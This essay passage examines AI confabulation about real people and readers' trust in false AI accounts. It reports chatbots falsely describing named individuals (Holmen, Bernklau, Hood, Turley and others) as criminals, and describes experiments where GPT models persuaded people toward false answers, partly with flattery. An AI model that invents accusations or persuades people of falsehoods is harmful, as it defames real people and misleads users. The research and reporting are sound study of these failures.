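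Facts near the end of a biography were also less accurate than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies open with widely repeated information, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. An account of a shipwreck usually ends with the outcome, which is where moral closure would appear.

These scores come from systems more than three years old, so they don't show how accurate current models' biographies are. Language models now do most of the splitting into claims, apparently with few mistakes. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. They found that 409 were faithful to the answer and that the model had missed three others.

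According to research reviewed in *ElementCheck* (2026), a checker's verdict can still depend on how finely it splits the text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) adds that FActScore's fact extraction suits only biographies. It describes a newer method, VeriScore, which works on other subjects, reads neighbouring sentences for context and extracts only verifiable claims.

That last improvement is a drawback when checking whether a model has cast someone as a hero. A method like VeriScore should skip "She was a woman of rare courage" because nobody can verify it. Splitting a text into separate claims can also hide an implied accusation. "The owner put off the repair" and "the hull gave way" may both be true, but the order of the two sentences suggests a cause that no record supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) also notes that the score measures only the accuracy of what the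 answer includes. A biography that leaves out a fraud conviction could score 100%.

### Real people, invented crimes

One false claim among 35 lowers a biography's score by only three points, even if the claim is that the person committed murder. ChatGPT made this kind of false claim about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, has no public profile. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it said he had killed two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence.

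ChatGPT invented the crimes and the sentence but correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by the European privacy group noyb. It is unclear how ChatGPT got these details. noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to consider fining the company. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web when asked about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer.

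ChatGPT's answer to Holmen has a villain, victims and a punishment, though according to noyb he only wanted to know what information it had about him. So a model can invent a villain even when the prompt doesn't call for one, which models rarely seem to do in fiction.

In 2024, the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and home town, Tübingen, into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it presented his articles. Copilot described him as a 54-year-old who had been charged with abusing children, had confessed and was "ashamed and remorseful", according to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. Other answers described him as an undertaker who exploited grieving women and, according to a German television report transcribed by the video-translation company alugha, a 37-year-old drug addict who had escaped and taken hostages.

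Bernklau had spent decades covering trials in Tübingen, and heise reports that the criminals in these answers were defendants in cases he had written about. So the crimes were largely real, but Copilot falsely attributed them to Bernklau. The authorities rejected his criminal complaint because they could not identify a human author. The accusations disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned within days.

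In 2005 Brian Hood discovered that Note Printing Australia, the central bank subsidiary where he worked, was bribing foreign officials, and he reported it. ChatGPT falsely said that he had pleaded guilty to paying the bribes himself and been convicted. According to The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, it also said he had served 30 months in jail. Whole paragraphs of correct names, dates and places surrounded the false claims.

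Hood, by then the mayor of an Australian shire, announced in 2023 that he would sue OpenAI. He later gave up the case, mainly because of the cost. OpenAI had also corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when asked about his past, which limited the damages he could expect.

In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, the American law professor Jonathan Turley (2023) recounts how another law professor, Eugene Volokh, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. Volokh requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. One example falsely said that Turley taught at Georgetown University and that a former student had accused him of harassing her on a class trip to Alaska. It quoted a supposed *Washington Post* article from March 2018.

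Turley is a real law professor, but he works at George Washington University and has never taught at Georgetown. ChatGPT invented the trip, the accusation and the article. It apparently also made baseless accusations against two other professors in the same answer. The villain's role came from the user, who asked for five people to fill it, much as it would if someone asked "Who was to blame?" about the steamer.

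### What happened in court

Volokh keeps a running list of such disputes in Reason's *Large Libel Models*. The table lists the best-documented lawsuits of 2025 and 2026. The statements in the Starbuck, Keene and MacIsaac cases are the plaintiffs' allegations.

| Case | Statement in dispute | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host was sued for embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
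| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled in 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist committed sexual crimes | Judge let the case proceed, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | An author murdered three women | Judge let part of the case proceed, September 2026 |
| MacIsaac v. Google | A fiddler had convictions for sexual offences | Plaintiff withdrew, August 2026 |
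| Two Munich publishers and Google | The publishers had links to scams | Temporary injunction against Google, 2026 |

In the Walters case, a journalist used ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. According to Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary wrongly described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with it, of fraud and embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because Walters had not shown that the journalist believed the accusation.

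Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, filed both of the suits under that name. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that he settled the first. In the second, he alleges that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He also alleges that Google's systems cited sources that did not exist.

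James Keene is suing Google for defamation over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. He alleges that in May 2025 they described him as serving a life sentence for three murders and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say this. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he amended the complaint in October 2026 to add newer statements, including one that he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin". None of his allegations has been proved.

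Another of these summaries described the musician Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. Within weeks, a First Nation in Nova Scotia had read it and cancelled one of his concerts. The First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million but ended the lawsuit six months later.

The Munich case resembles Turley's because the accusation could come from the query. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the false summary appeared when people added the word "scam" to the publishers' names, a search that Google's own autocomplete suggested. The injunction is temporary, and the ruling is preliminary. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) reports that most early suits in the United States have struggled, partly because courts apply ordinary defamation rules.

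### Why a court reporter becomes the criminal

In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, explains what happened to Bernklau. Bernklau's byline was on hundreds of reports about abuse and fraud, so a question about him made words about abuse and fraud likely in the answer. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require the model to have a preference for villains.

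Thorne explains the Walters case in the same way. Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights, and the lawsuit that the journalist was writing about involved a gun-rights foundation, so the two probably occurred in similar texts. (Thorne's article says that Walters won his suit, but he lost it.)

Words appearing together don't fully explain why Copilot made Bernklau the defendant, since court reports also mention a judge, lawyers and a victim. German newspapers often leave out a defendant's name and write something like "a 54-year-old man from Tübingen". The reporter's byline may then be the only full name on the page, and Copilot's phrase "a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau" looks like the same wording with a name added. If so, Copilot filled the gap with the nearest name rather than inventing a more satisfying story.

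Bernklau's case may not involve an evidence gap. Copilot combines a language model with results from Microsoft's search engine, so it may have retrieved his articles and mixed up who had done what. The error would then be closer to the confused translations in which a bus pays a lorry driver's fine.

The television series *Black Bird* tells how Keene, then a prisoner himself, tried to get a confession from Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer serving a life sentence. The summaries Keene complains about may have attributed Hall's sentence to him, just as Copilot attributed to Bernklau the crimes of the people he wrote about.

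Hood's case is the hardest to explain by the idea that models prefer morally satisfying stories. The true story already had a brave whistleblower, corrupt officials, guilty pleas and heavy penalties, so a model with that preference could have told it accurately. Instead, the model described Hood, the whistleblower, as one of the convicts. The simpler explanation predicts this kind of error, because Hood's name often appears beside words such as "bribery" and "guilty".

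The invented crime stories usually end in punishment. Holmen got 21 years in prison, Hood 30 months and Keene life. This looks like a preference for moral closure, but it could also come from how newspapers report crime. They usually wait for an arrest or a conviction before naming a criminal, so accounts of named criminals tend to include a punishment whether or not readers want one.

Copilot's answer to a question about whether Bernklau was really a father did go further than any court report, because it included the moral judgement that it was "unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past has a family". The mistaken identity alone may be enough to produce this kind of remark, since disapproval follows naturally once the text has described a man as a child abuser. Comparing Copilot's answers with Bernklau's articles would show how much else was added, including whether the confession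 and the remorse belonged to a real defendant.

The reports describe no real connection between Holmen, Starbuck or MacIsaac and the crimes. The answer about Holmen may reflect a pattern in the news, where private people seldom appear under their full names unless something terrible has happened. A model that has learned this pattern could describe someone with an unfamiliar name as a murderer or a victim. But this is a guess about a single answer, and a pull towards moral storylines would explain that answer just as well.

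Researchers could test the two explanations by asking a model to identify reporters who cover different subjects, such as trials, sea rescues, chess tournaments and property auctions. The reporters in each group should have written similar numbers of articles. If the model simply links names to nearby words, it should mistake chess reporters for champions and auction reporters for buyers about as often as it mistakes court reporters for defendants. If it is especially prone to assigning moral roles, it should make this kind of mistake more often with reporters who cover trials and rescues.

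### Honours, good deeds and a borrowed hero

Invented praise is documented far less often than invented crime, but the FActScore study includes some examples. Min and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen facts that annotators had marked as unsupported in Perplexity's biographies. A third simply contradicted a number, date or name, such as the year a fighter became an American citizen. These errors are mostly neutral filler.

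The paper prints ten examples to illustrate the kinds of error. Six make the subject look better, and none makes anyone look worse. Perplexity said that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. It said that the politician William Waldegrave was the grandson of a king, and it described a film that had failed commercially as successful. It also credited a director with several awards for one film, although that mistake came from Wikipedia.

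Only two of the six have moral content. One says that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to various charities. His Wikipedia page doesn't mention this, but it may well be true. The other says that Chadwick Boseman's achievements will "prove to be as heroic as those of the characters he portrayed". This is the only example that presents someone as a hero, and Perplexity copied the sentence rather than inventing it. It came from a *Guardian* writer whom Wikipedia quotes, but Perplexity dropped the quotation marks.

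Ten examples chosen to illustrate categories can't establish that errors lean towards praise. Even if they do, the subject matter might be the reason. Most people with Wikipedia pages have them because of their achievements, so a biography consists largely of awards, films and offices, and a mistake about an award is likely to produce another award. To test whether the model itself has a positive bias, researchers could look at errors in the biographies of notorious criminals. A model with a positive bias would portray them as kinder than they were, while one that favours moral storylines might portray them as worse.

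FActScore's categories don't record rescues or survival, and the study covers people's lives rather than events such as battles, shipwrecks or massacres. Holocaust history would be an especially serious test, because an invented rescue or false testimony could mislead students and give deniers errors to cite. The test would need a careful baseline, because survivors left most of the testimony and a model could describe survival too often for that reason alone. Researchers could check its answers against deportation lists and death records, which preserve the fates of many people who left no testimony.

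Invented documents make invented events harder to dismiss. The false story about Turley included the name of a newspaper, a date and a quotation. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then repeated the accusation. Someone who saw it in both places might have thought it had two independent sources. An archivist asked for a letter that never existed faces a similar problem, because searching takes time and failing to find the letter doesn't prove that nobody wrote it.

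### Why the known cases can't give the true ratio

Almost all the publicly known cases involve villains, which is unsurprising because people have little reason to complain about false praise. A defamation suit requires a damaging statement, so nobody sues because a chatbot credited them with a medal they didn't win. Outside the courts, some people may be happy to leave an invented degree uncorrected.

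The effect on the ratio can be very large. Suppose models write a million biographies and invent honours ten times as often as crimes. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| | Invented crimes | Invented honours |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies containing one | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a case becomes public | 2% | 0.01% |
| Publicly known cases | 20 | 1 |

Suppose models invent ten honours for every crime, and 2% of the invented crimes become public but only 0.01% of the invented honours do. The public cases would then include 20 crimes for every honour, a ratio that is wrong by a factor of 200 (2% divided by 0.01%). Nobody knows the real percentages, so nobody can correct the public count for them.

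The same filter also affects which false accusations become known. A false claim of murder is more likely to become international news than a false claim of an unpaid parking fine, so the known cases are more dramatic than the typical one. People also have to find out what a chatbot has written about them, and then need money or publicity to pursue it. Hood had publicity but not enough money. Dead people can't complain, so most errors about history stay hidden.

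FActScore's biographies avoid this problem because Min and colleagues chose the people before they knew what the systems would write. They also published the annotated facts. ChatGPT wrote approximately 157 of the biographies, which works out to roughly 1,700 unsupported facts. Coders could mark each one as favourable to someone, damaging to someone or neither, and code the supported facts the same way as a baseline. If 3% of the unsupported facts added a good deed or an honour and 1% added a crime, that would be about 51 facts against 17, enough to show which is more common in that sample.

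The result would apply only to 2023 models and to people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, which leaves out Holmen. To learn how often a model falsely calls a private person a murderer, researchers would have to ask it about a large random sample of private people, preferably with their permission, and check the answers with them.

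## Do readers trust a false account more when it makes a good story?

The First Nation that cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert had believed a false summary. We can't tell from this case whether people believed it because it was a striking story or simply because it appeared above Google's search results. To find out what makes a false account convincing, researchers have to change one feature of a text at a time and compare how readers respond.

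Suppose a model tells one reader that the steamer "struck a rock and sank within the hour", and tells another the story about the negligent owner, the brave mate and the inquiry. Both accounts are false. If the second reader is more convinced, the moral closure might be the reason. But the second account is also longer and more detailed, and it has more narrative coherence because it gives a cause for the sinking. It may also read more smoothly or sound more certain.

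The longer story deserves less trust, because every part of it has to be true. If there is a 50% chance that the owner postponed a repair, and a 50% chance that an inquiry would then have ruined him, the chance of both is only 25%. Yet people often find the longer story more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. A second group of forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was higher, although its scenario required an invasion as well as the break. The invasion supplies a cause, which makes the break easier to imagine. Neither scenario has a hero or a deserved outcome, so a plausible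 cause can be enough to make a longer story more believable.

### Credibility after a hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara followed each of their five retelling experiments with a test on about 200 people. Some read an original text, and others read the version the model wrote for a human reader after 100 retellings. The retold texts were shorter and smoother but were not moral stories. The researchers did not compare true texts with false ones.

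Trust rose most clearly for two texts about artificial sweeteners, one worded very tentatively and the other very assertively. Readers rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reader's rating | Tentative text: original | Tentative text: retold | Assertive text: original | Assertive text: retold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
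| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

A more confident tone can't explain both increases in trust, because retelling made tentative texts firmer and assertive texts milder. Readers thought the retold versions of both texts expressed a more suitable level of confidence, and they may have been right. Ghafouri and Ferrara deliberately wrote some of the originals to sound extreme, and a text that treats a claim about sweeteners as beyond all doubt deserves some suspicion. Part of the increase may therefore reflect good judgement about odd wording, and retelling an ordinary article might raise trust much less.

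Despite the higher ratings, readers were no more willing to use sweeteners. They were more willing to share the texts, especially the tentative one, whose rating for sharing rose from 3.19 to 4.20. People might therefore share a false account even if they wouldn't act on it.

Retelling did not help the other texts in the same way. Readers of the original news item about the libraries answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, while readers of the retold version answered 42% correctly. Only 2% of those who read the retold version knew how many jobs the project would create, and 1% could identify the councilman who opposed it. They partly noticed that information was missing, rating the item less informative than readers of the original did (2.86 against 3.49). Readers of the retold text on data privacy found it less fair to the different points of view than readers of the original did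 (4.85 against 5.90). They were also somewhat less inclined to call organisations irresponsible for failing to balance the competing concerns. If the retelling had turned the text into a story about villains, we would expect them to assign more blame.

### Longer answers, specific examples and surer wording

Length alone can raise trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to questions, with explanations of varying length. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which are now very old, but the finding is about how people read, which has probably changed less than the models have.

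Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. People had less confidence in answers that included "I am not sure" than in those that included "I am somewhat sure". Since readers respond to expressed doubt, a model that invents the steamer's last voyage but labels it a guess should do less harm than one that tells the same story without that label.

These results make it harder to compare a moral storyline with neutral filler. An answer about a negligent owner and a brave mate will usually be longer than one about a rock. If readers trust the longer answer more, its length may be the reason, and a long description of the cargo might have raised their trust just as much.

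Specific detail can also make an answer seem trustworthy. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowd workers compared pairs of answers and chose the one they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant sources and covered the question well. The other covered only one aspect of the question or came from the model's memory without any sources. The workers preferred the better answer in only 84 of 300 comparisons. After reading truthful explanations of where each answer came from or what it left out, they preferred it in 165.

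Workers often commented that they trusted the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Specific examples, accurate or not, often made an answer seem more trustworthy. However, Łajewska and Balog varied the quality of the answers rather than their truth, and some of the weaker answers may have been entirely correct. Six workers completed all five sets of questions, so the 300 comparisons reflect the habits of a few people.

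Explanations can also make people feel that they understand a model when they don't. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanation of its first answer raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. They were not judging whether the model's answers were right.

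Similar overconfidence appeared when people used AI to check facts. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. People had little confidence in their judgements without help, but with help their average confidence was above 0.6 even when they were wrong. It was higher when they saw retrieved passages than when they saw only a model's explanation or explanations for both sides.

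### Do explanations make wrong answers more convincing?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answers. They recruited high-school graduates to judge solutions to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, and each group saw different material with the answers.

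| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points, but of wrong answers by only about four. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the 95% interval around the four-point difference extends about 14 points either way. The full reasoning did not raise acceptance of wrong answers.

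They define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, compared with 43.9% for those who saw a one-sided argument. It was lowest, at 40.9%, for those who saw arguments for and against. If that result holds in a larger study, a model could make its account of the steamer safer by adding the reasons to doubt it.

People who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers it came with, although half of all the answers in the study were wrong. Those who didn't find it helpful accepted 35.6%. The researchers didn't control who found the reasoning helpful, so the comparison can't show that a satisfying explanation caused the trust. People may have called an explanation helpful when they already agreed with the answer.

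### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated errors cancel out the appeal of a fluent account. They let an assistant build up a good or bad record. In the first of their four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make up information.

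For the first four questions, one group of students had a model that always argued for the right answer, another had one that was right half the time, and a third had one that was always wrong. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time.

The model changed the student's answer to the fifth question 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. The last figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the researchers had chosen a question on which each student was very unsure. They estimated the chance of a switch without any real persuasion as:

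chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

Average confidence in the original answer was 21%, so about 40% of students might have switched anyway. The 61% also comes from fewer than 40 students, though it was still significantly above the chance level.

The model had no clear advantage when it argued for the truth. On the fifth question, it succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

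The second experiment was the same, except that another 128 students never learned the correct answers. An assistant that had been wrong on the first four questions persuaded 89% of students on the fifth, and one that had been right on all four persuaded 90%. Someone who asks about an obscure steamer is in much the same position, because nobody will tell them whether the brave mate existed.

#### Arguments compared with a bare assertion

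The third experiment is the best evidence that supporting material can make a falsehood more believable. Jones and colleagues chose a last question that each of 420 students had answered correctly with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the false answer. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line message stating that the false answer was correct.

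| Type of advice and earlier record | Persuaded, after learning the earlier correct answers | Persuaded, without learning them |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| One line, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| One line, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

After a conversation, 42% of students gave up a correct answer, compared with 17% after a one-line message. The conversations included reasons, examples and replies to objections, so the experiment can't show which of these changed students' minds. The advisors also gave arguments about physics and probability rather than telling stories about people. In a later analysis, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, although the researchers had not assigned which advisors would use it.

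Prior knowledge gave people some protection against false arguments. Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments and estimated that when people began 50% confident, a model arguing for the truth had only about a one-point advantage over one arguing for a falsehood. When people began 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points. This protection is weakest where evidence is missing, because readers usually know nothing that contradicts the invented account.

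In the fourth experiment, people ended up choosing the advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a human. Those figures include conversations in which the advisor agreed with the person from the start. On the last question, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer, but only 33% of the time when arguing for a false one. GPT-5's success rate fell less, from 78% to 63%. Some falsehoods may sound better coming from a model than from a person struggling to defend them.

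### Do stories persuade more than arguments?

Psychologists have found that stories change beliefs, though usually not by much. *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 results on beliefs from 7,376 people. Reading, hearing or watching a story had a correlation of 0.17 with holding beliefs that matched it, and 0.19 with holding matching attitudes. A correlation of 0.17 means roughly that someone who has encountered the story will be closer to its view than someone who hasn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

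This shows that stories can persuade, but not that they persuade better than arguments. In *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*, Zebregs and colleagues (2015) combined studies that compared stories with statistics. Statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Belief is the more relevant outcome for a question of fact, such as whether the owner caused the sinking.

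Becoming absorbed in a story may make people less critical of it. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Green and Brock found that readers who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs closer to those it implied and marked fewer passages as ringing false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. In one of the stories, a psychiatric patient kills a young girl, so readers evidently don't need an ending in which people get what they deserve to become absorbed or change their beliefs.

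*ARGUS* (2026) also linked storytelling to persuasion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Comments that scored higher for narrativity (how story-like they were) were more likely to succeed. The full range of scores was more informative about success than a simple division into stories and non-stories. The researchers observed existing comments, so a third factor could explain the link. For example, people with relevant experience may tell more stories and also know more about the subject. The study did not separate true stories from false ones.

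A story can raise trust in the teller without changing anyone's view of the issue. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), each participant read stories built mainly around either people's experiences or their opinions. The experience-based stories produced more respect for, and trust in, people with different perspectives, but did not directly change participants' positions. A reader might similarly come to admire the steamer's mate without becoming more certain that he existed.

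*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two earlier experiments with language models in which emotional messages appeared less persuasive than logical, unemotional ones. A moral story with heroes and villains can be told in either style, so these findings cast more doubt on the persuasiveness of emotional language than on that of moral stories.

Conspiracy theories come closer to moral storylines, because they usually have secret villains and innocent victims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can talk people into such theories, and earlier experiments found that they can also talk people out of them. The paper reviews evidence that models persuade mainly by supplying many relevant facts, and suggests that made-up ones might work too. If models can persuade people to either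 accept or reject a story with a villain, the villain can't be the main source of their influence. A fair comparison would also need equally detailed false theories that blame nobody, such as one that attributes an event to an accident.

### Does a deserved ending make an account more believable?

None of the studies described here compared trust in morally satisfying confabulations with trust in neutral ones. They varied length, expressed confidence, retelling, explanations, an assistant's track record or the use of stories, but not whether the ending was just.

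Two findings about people make it plausible that readers trust a false account more when it makes a good story. In a study by Callan and colleagues, students remembered a lottery prize as slightly smaller when the winner didn't deserve it, so a sense of justice can affect what people take to be the facts. In Pennington and Hastie's experiment, jurors were most confident when both sides presented their evidence in story order. But the jurors' confidence came from the order of the evidence, not from a just outcome, and the students were recalling a number rather than deciding whether to believe an account.

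An ending in which people get what they deserve could also make readers suspicious. Most people know that real events often end badly or remain unresolved, so they may wonder whether an account is too neat if the greedy owner loses everything and the brave mate saves everyone. The effect might depend on the subject, since it is fairly ordinary for an inquiry to punish a negligent owner but not for a storm to drown only the guilty.

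An experiment could test this with four false accounts of the same sinking, all equal in length and style. In two of them, the ship sinks because the owner was negligent. In the other two, it hits an unmarked rock and the owner is blameless. Within each pair, the owner loses his business in one account and collects the insurance in the other. If readers trust an account more when its ending is deserved, they should believe in the negligent owner's ruin more than in the blameless owner's. If they generally prefer cheerful endings, they would instead find the insurance payment more believable in both cases.

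The researchers would have to ask readers how likely the account is to be true, because readers can enjoy a story without believing it. They would also need about 400 readers for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. Including true accounts with the same range of endings would show whether a deserved ending makes readers worse at telling truth from falsehood or just more trusting overall.

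### Readers who grow suspicious

Readers don't always trust polished text. In the last of Ghafouri and Ferrara's reader experiments, people rated how genuine social media posts about a personal experience seemed. Retelling lowered the rating of a mildly emotional post from 5.25 to 3.72 out of 7, and that of a highly emotional one from 6.02 to 4.74. Readers also felt less connected to the writers and were less likely to expect the highly emotional post to stay with them (2.74 against 3.98). The same process had made a text about sweeteners seem more credible. An invented first-person account of the shipwreck might therefore raise more doubts than a calm summary containing the same falsehoods.

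Many people who notice errors become more cautious. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the participants who used language models, 31% said hallucinations had significantly reduced their trust, 20% reported a minor loss, and 49% reported no change. Some apparently lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination. About one in nine said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for instance by relying on ChatGPT for everyday questions but not for important decisions.

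The survey result is consistent with the finding that students kept following an assistant that was always wrong. The survey asked people about their trust, while Jones and colleagues measured whether people changed their answers. In their second experiment, students with a consistently wrong assistant rated it as incorrect more often than students with a reliable one did, even without learning the correct answers, but they followed its advice just as often.

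People can also check less carefully as the work gets harder. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and judged some well-formed but wrong answers credible. The researchers changed both the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds, so they can't attribute the errors to fluency alone.

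Fluency doesn't automatically make machine text more believable than human text, either. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 918 judgements of news fragments written by people and by models, and found no significant difference in how legitimate the two kinds of text seemed. They describe a "fluency trap" in which smooth writing hides its origin, but they did not measure or vary the fragments' fluency.

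Readers usually need some sign that an account is wrong before they notice an error. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, more than half of those who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and some mentioned answers that were inconsistent or contradicted common sense. A coherent account of an obscure event may show none of these signs. Someone who believed an invented story about a brave mate would have had no error to report, so the survey can't measure how often readers believe such stories.
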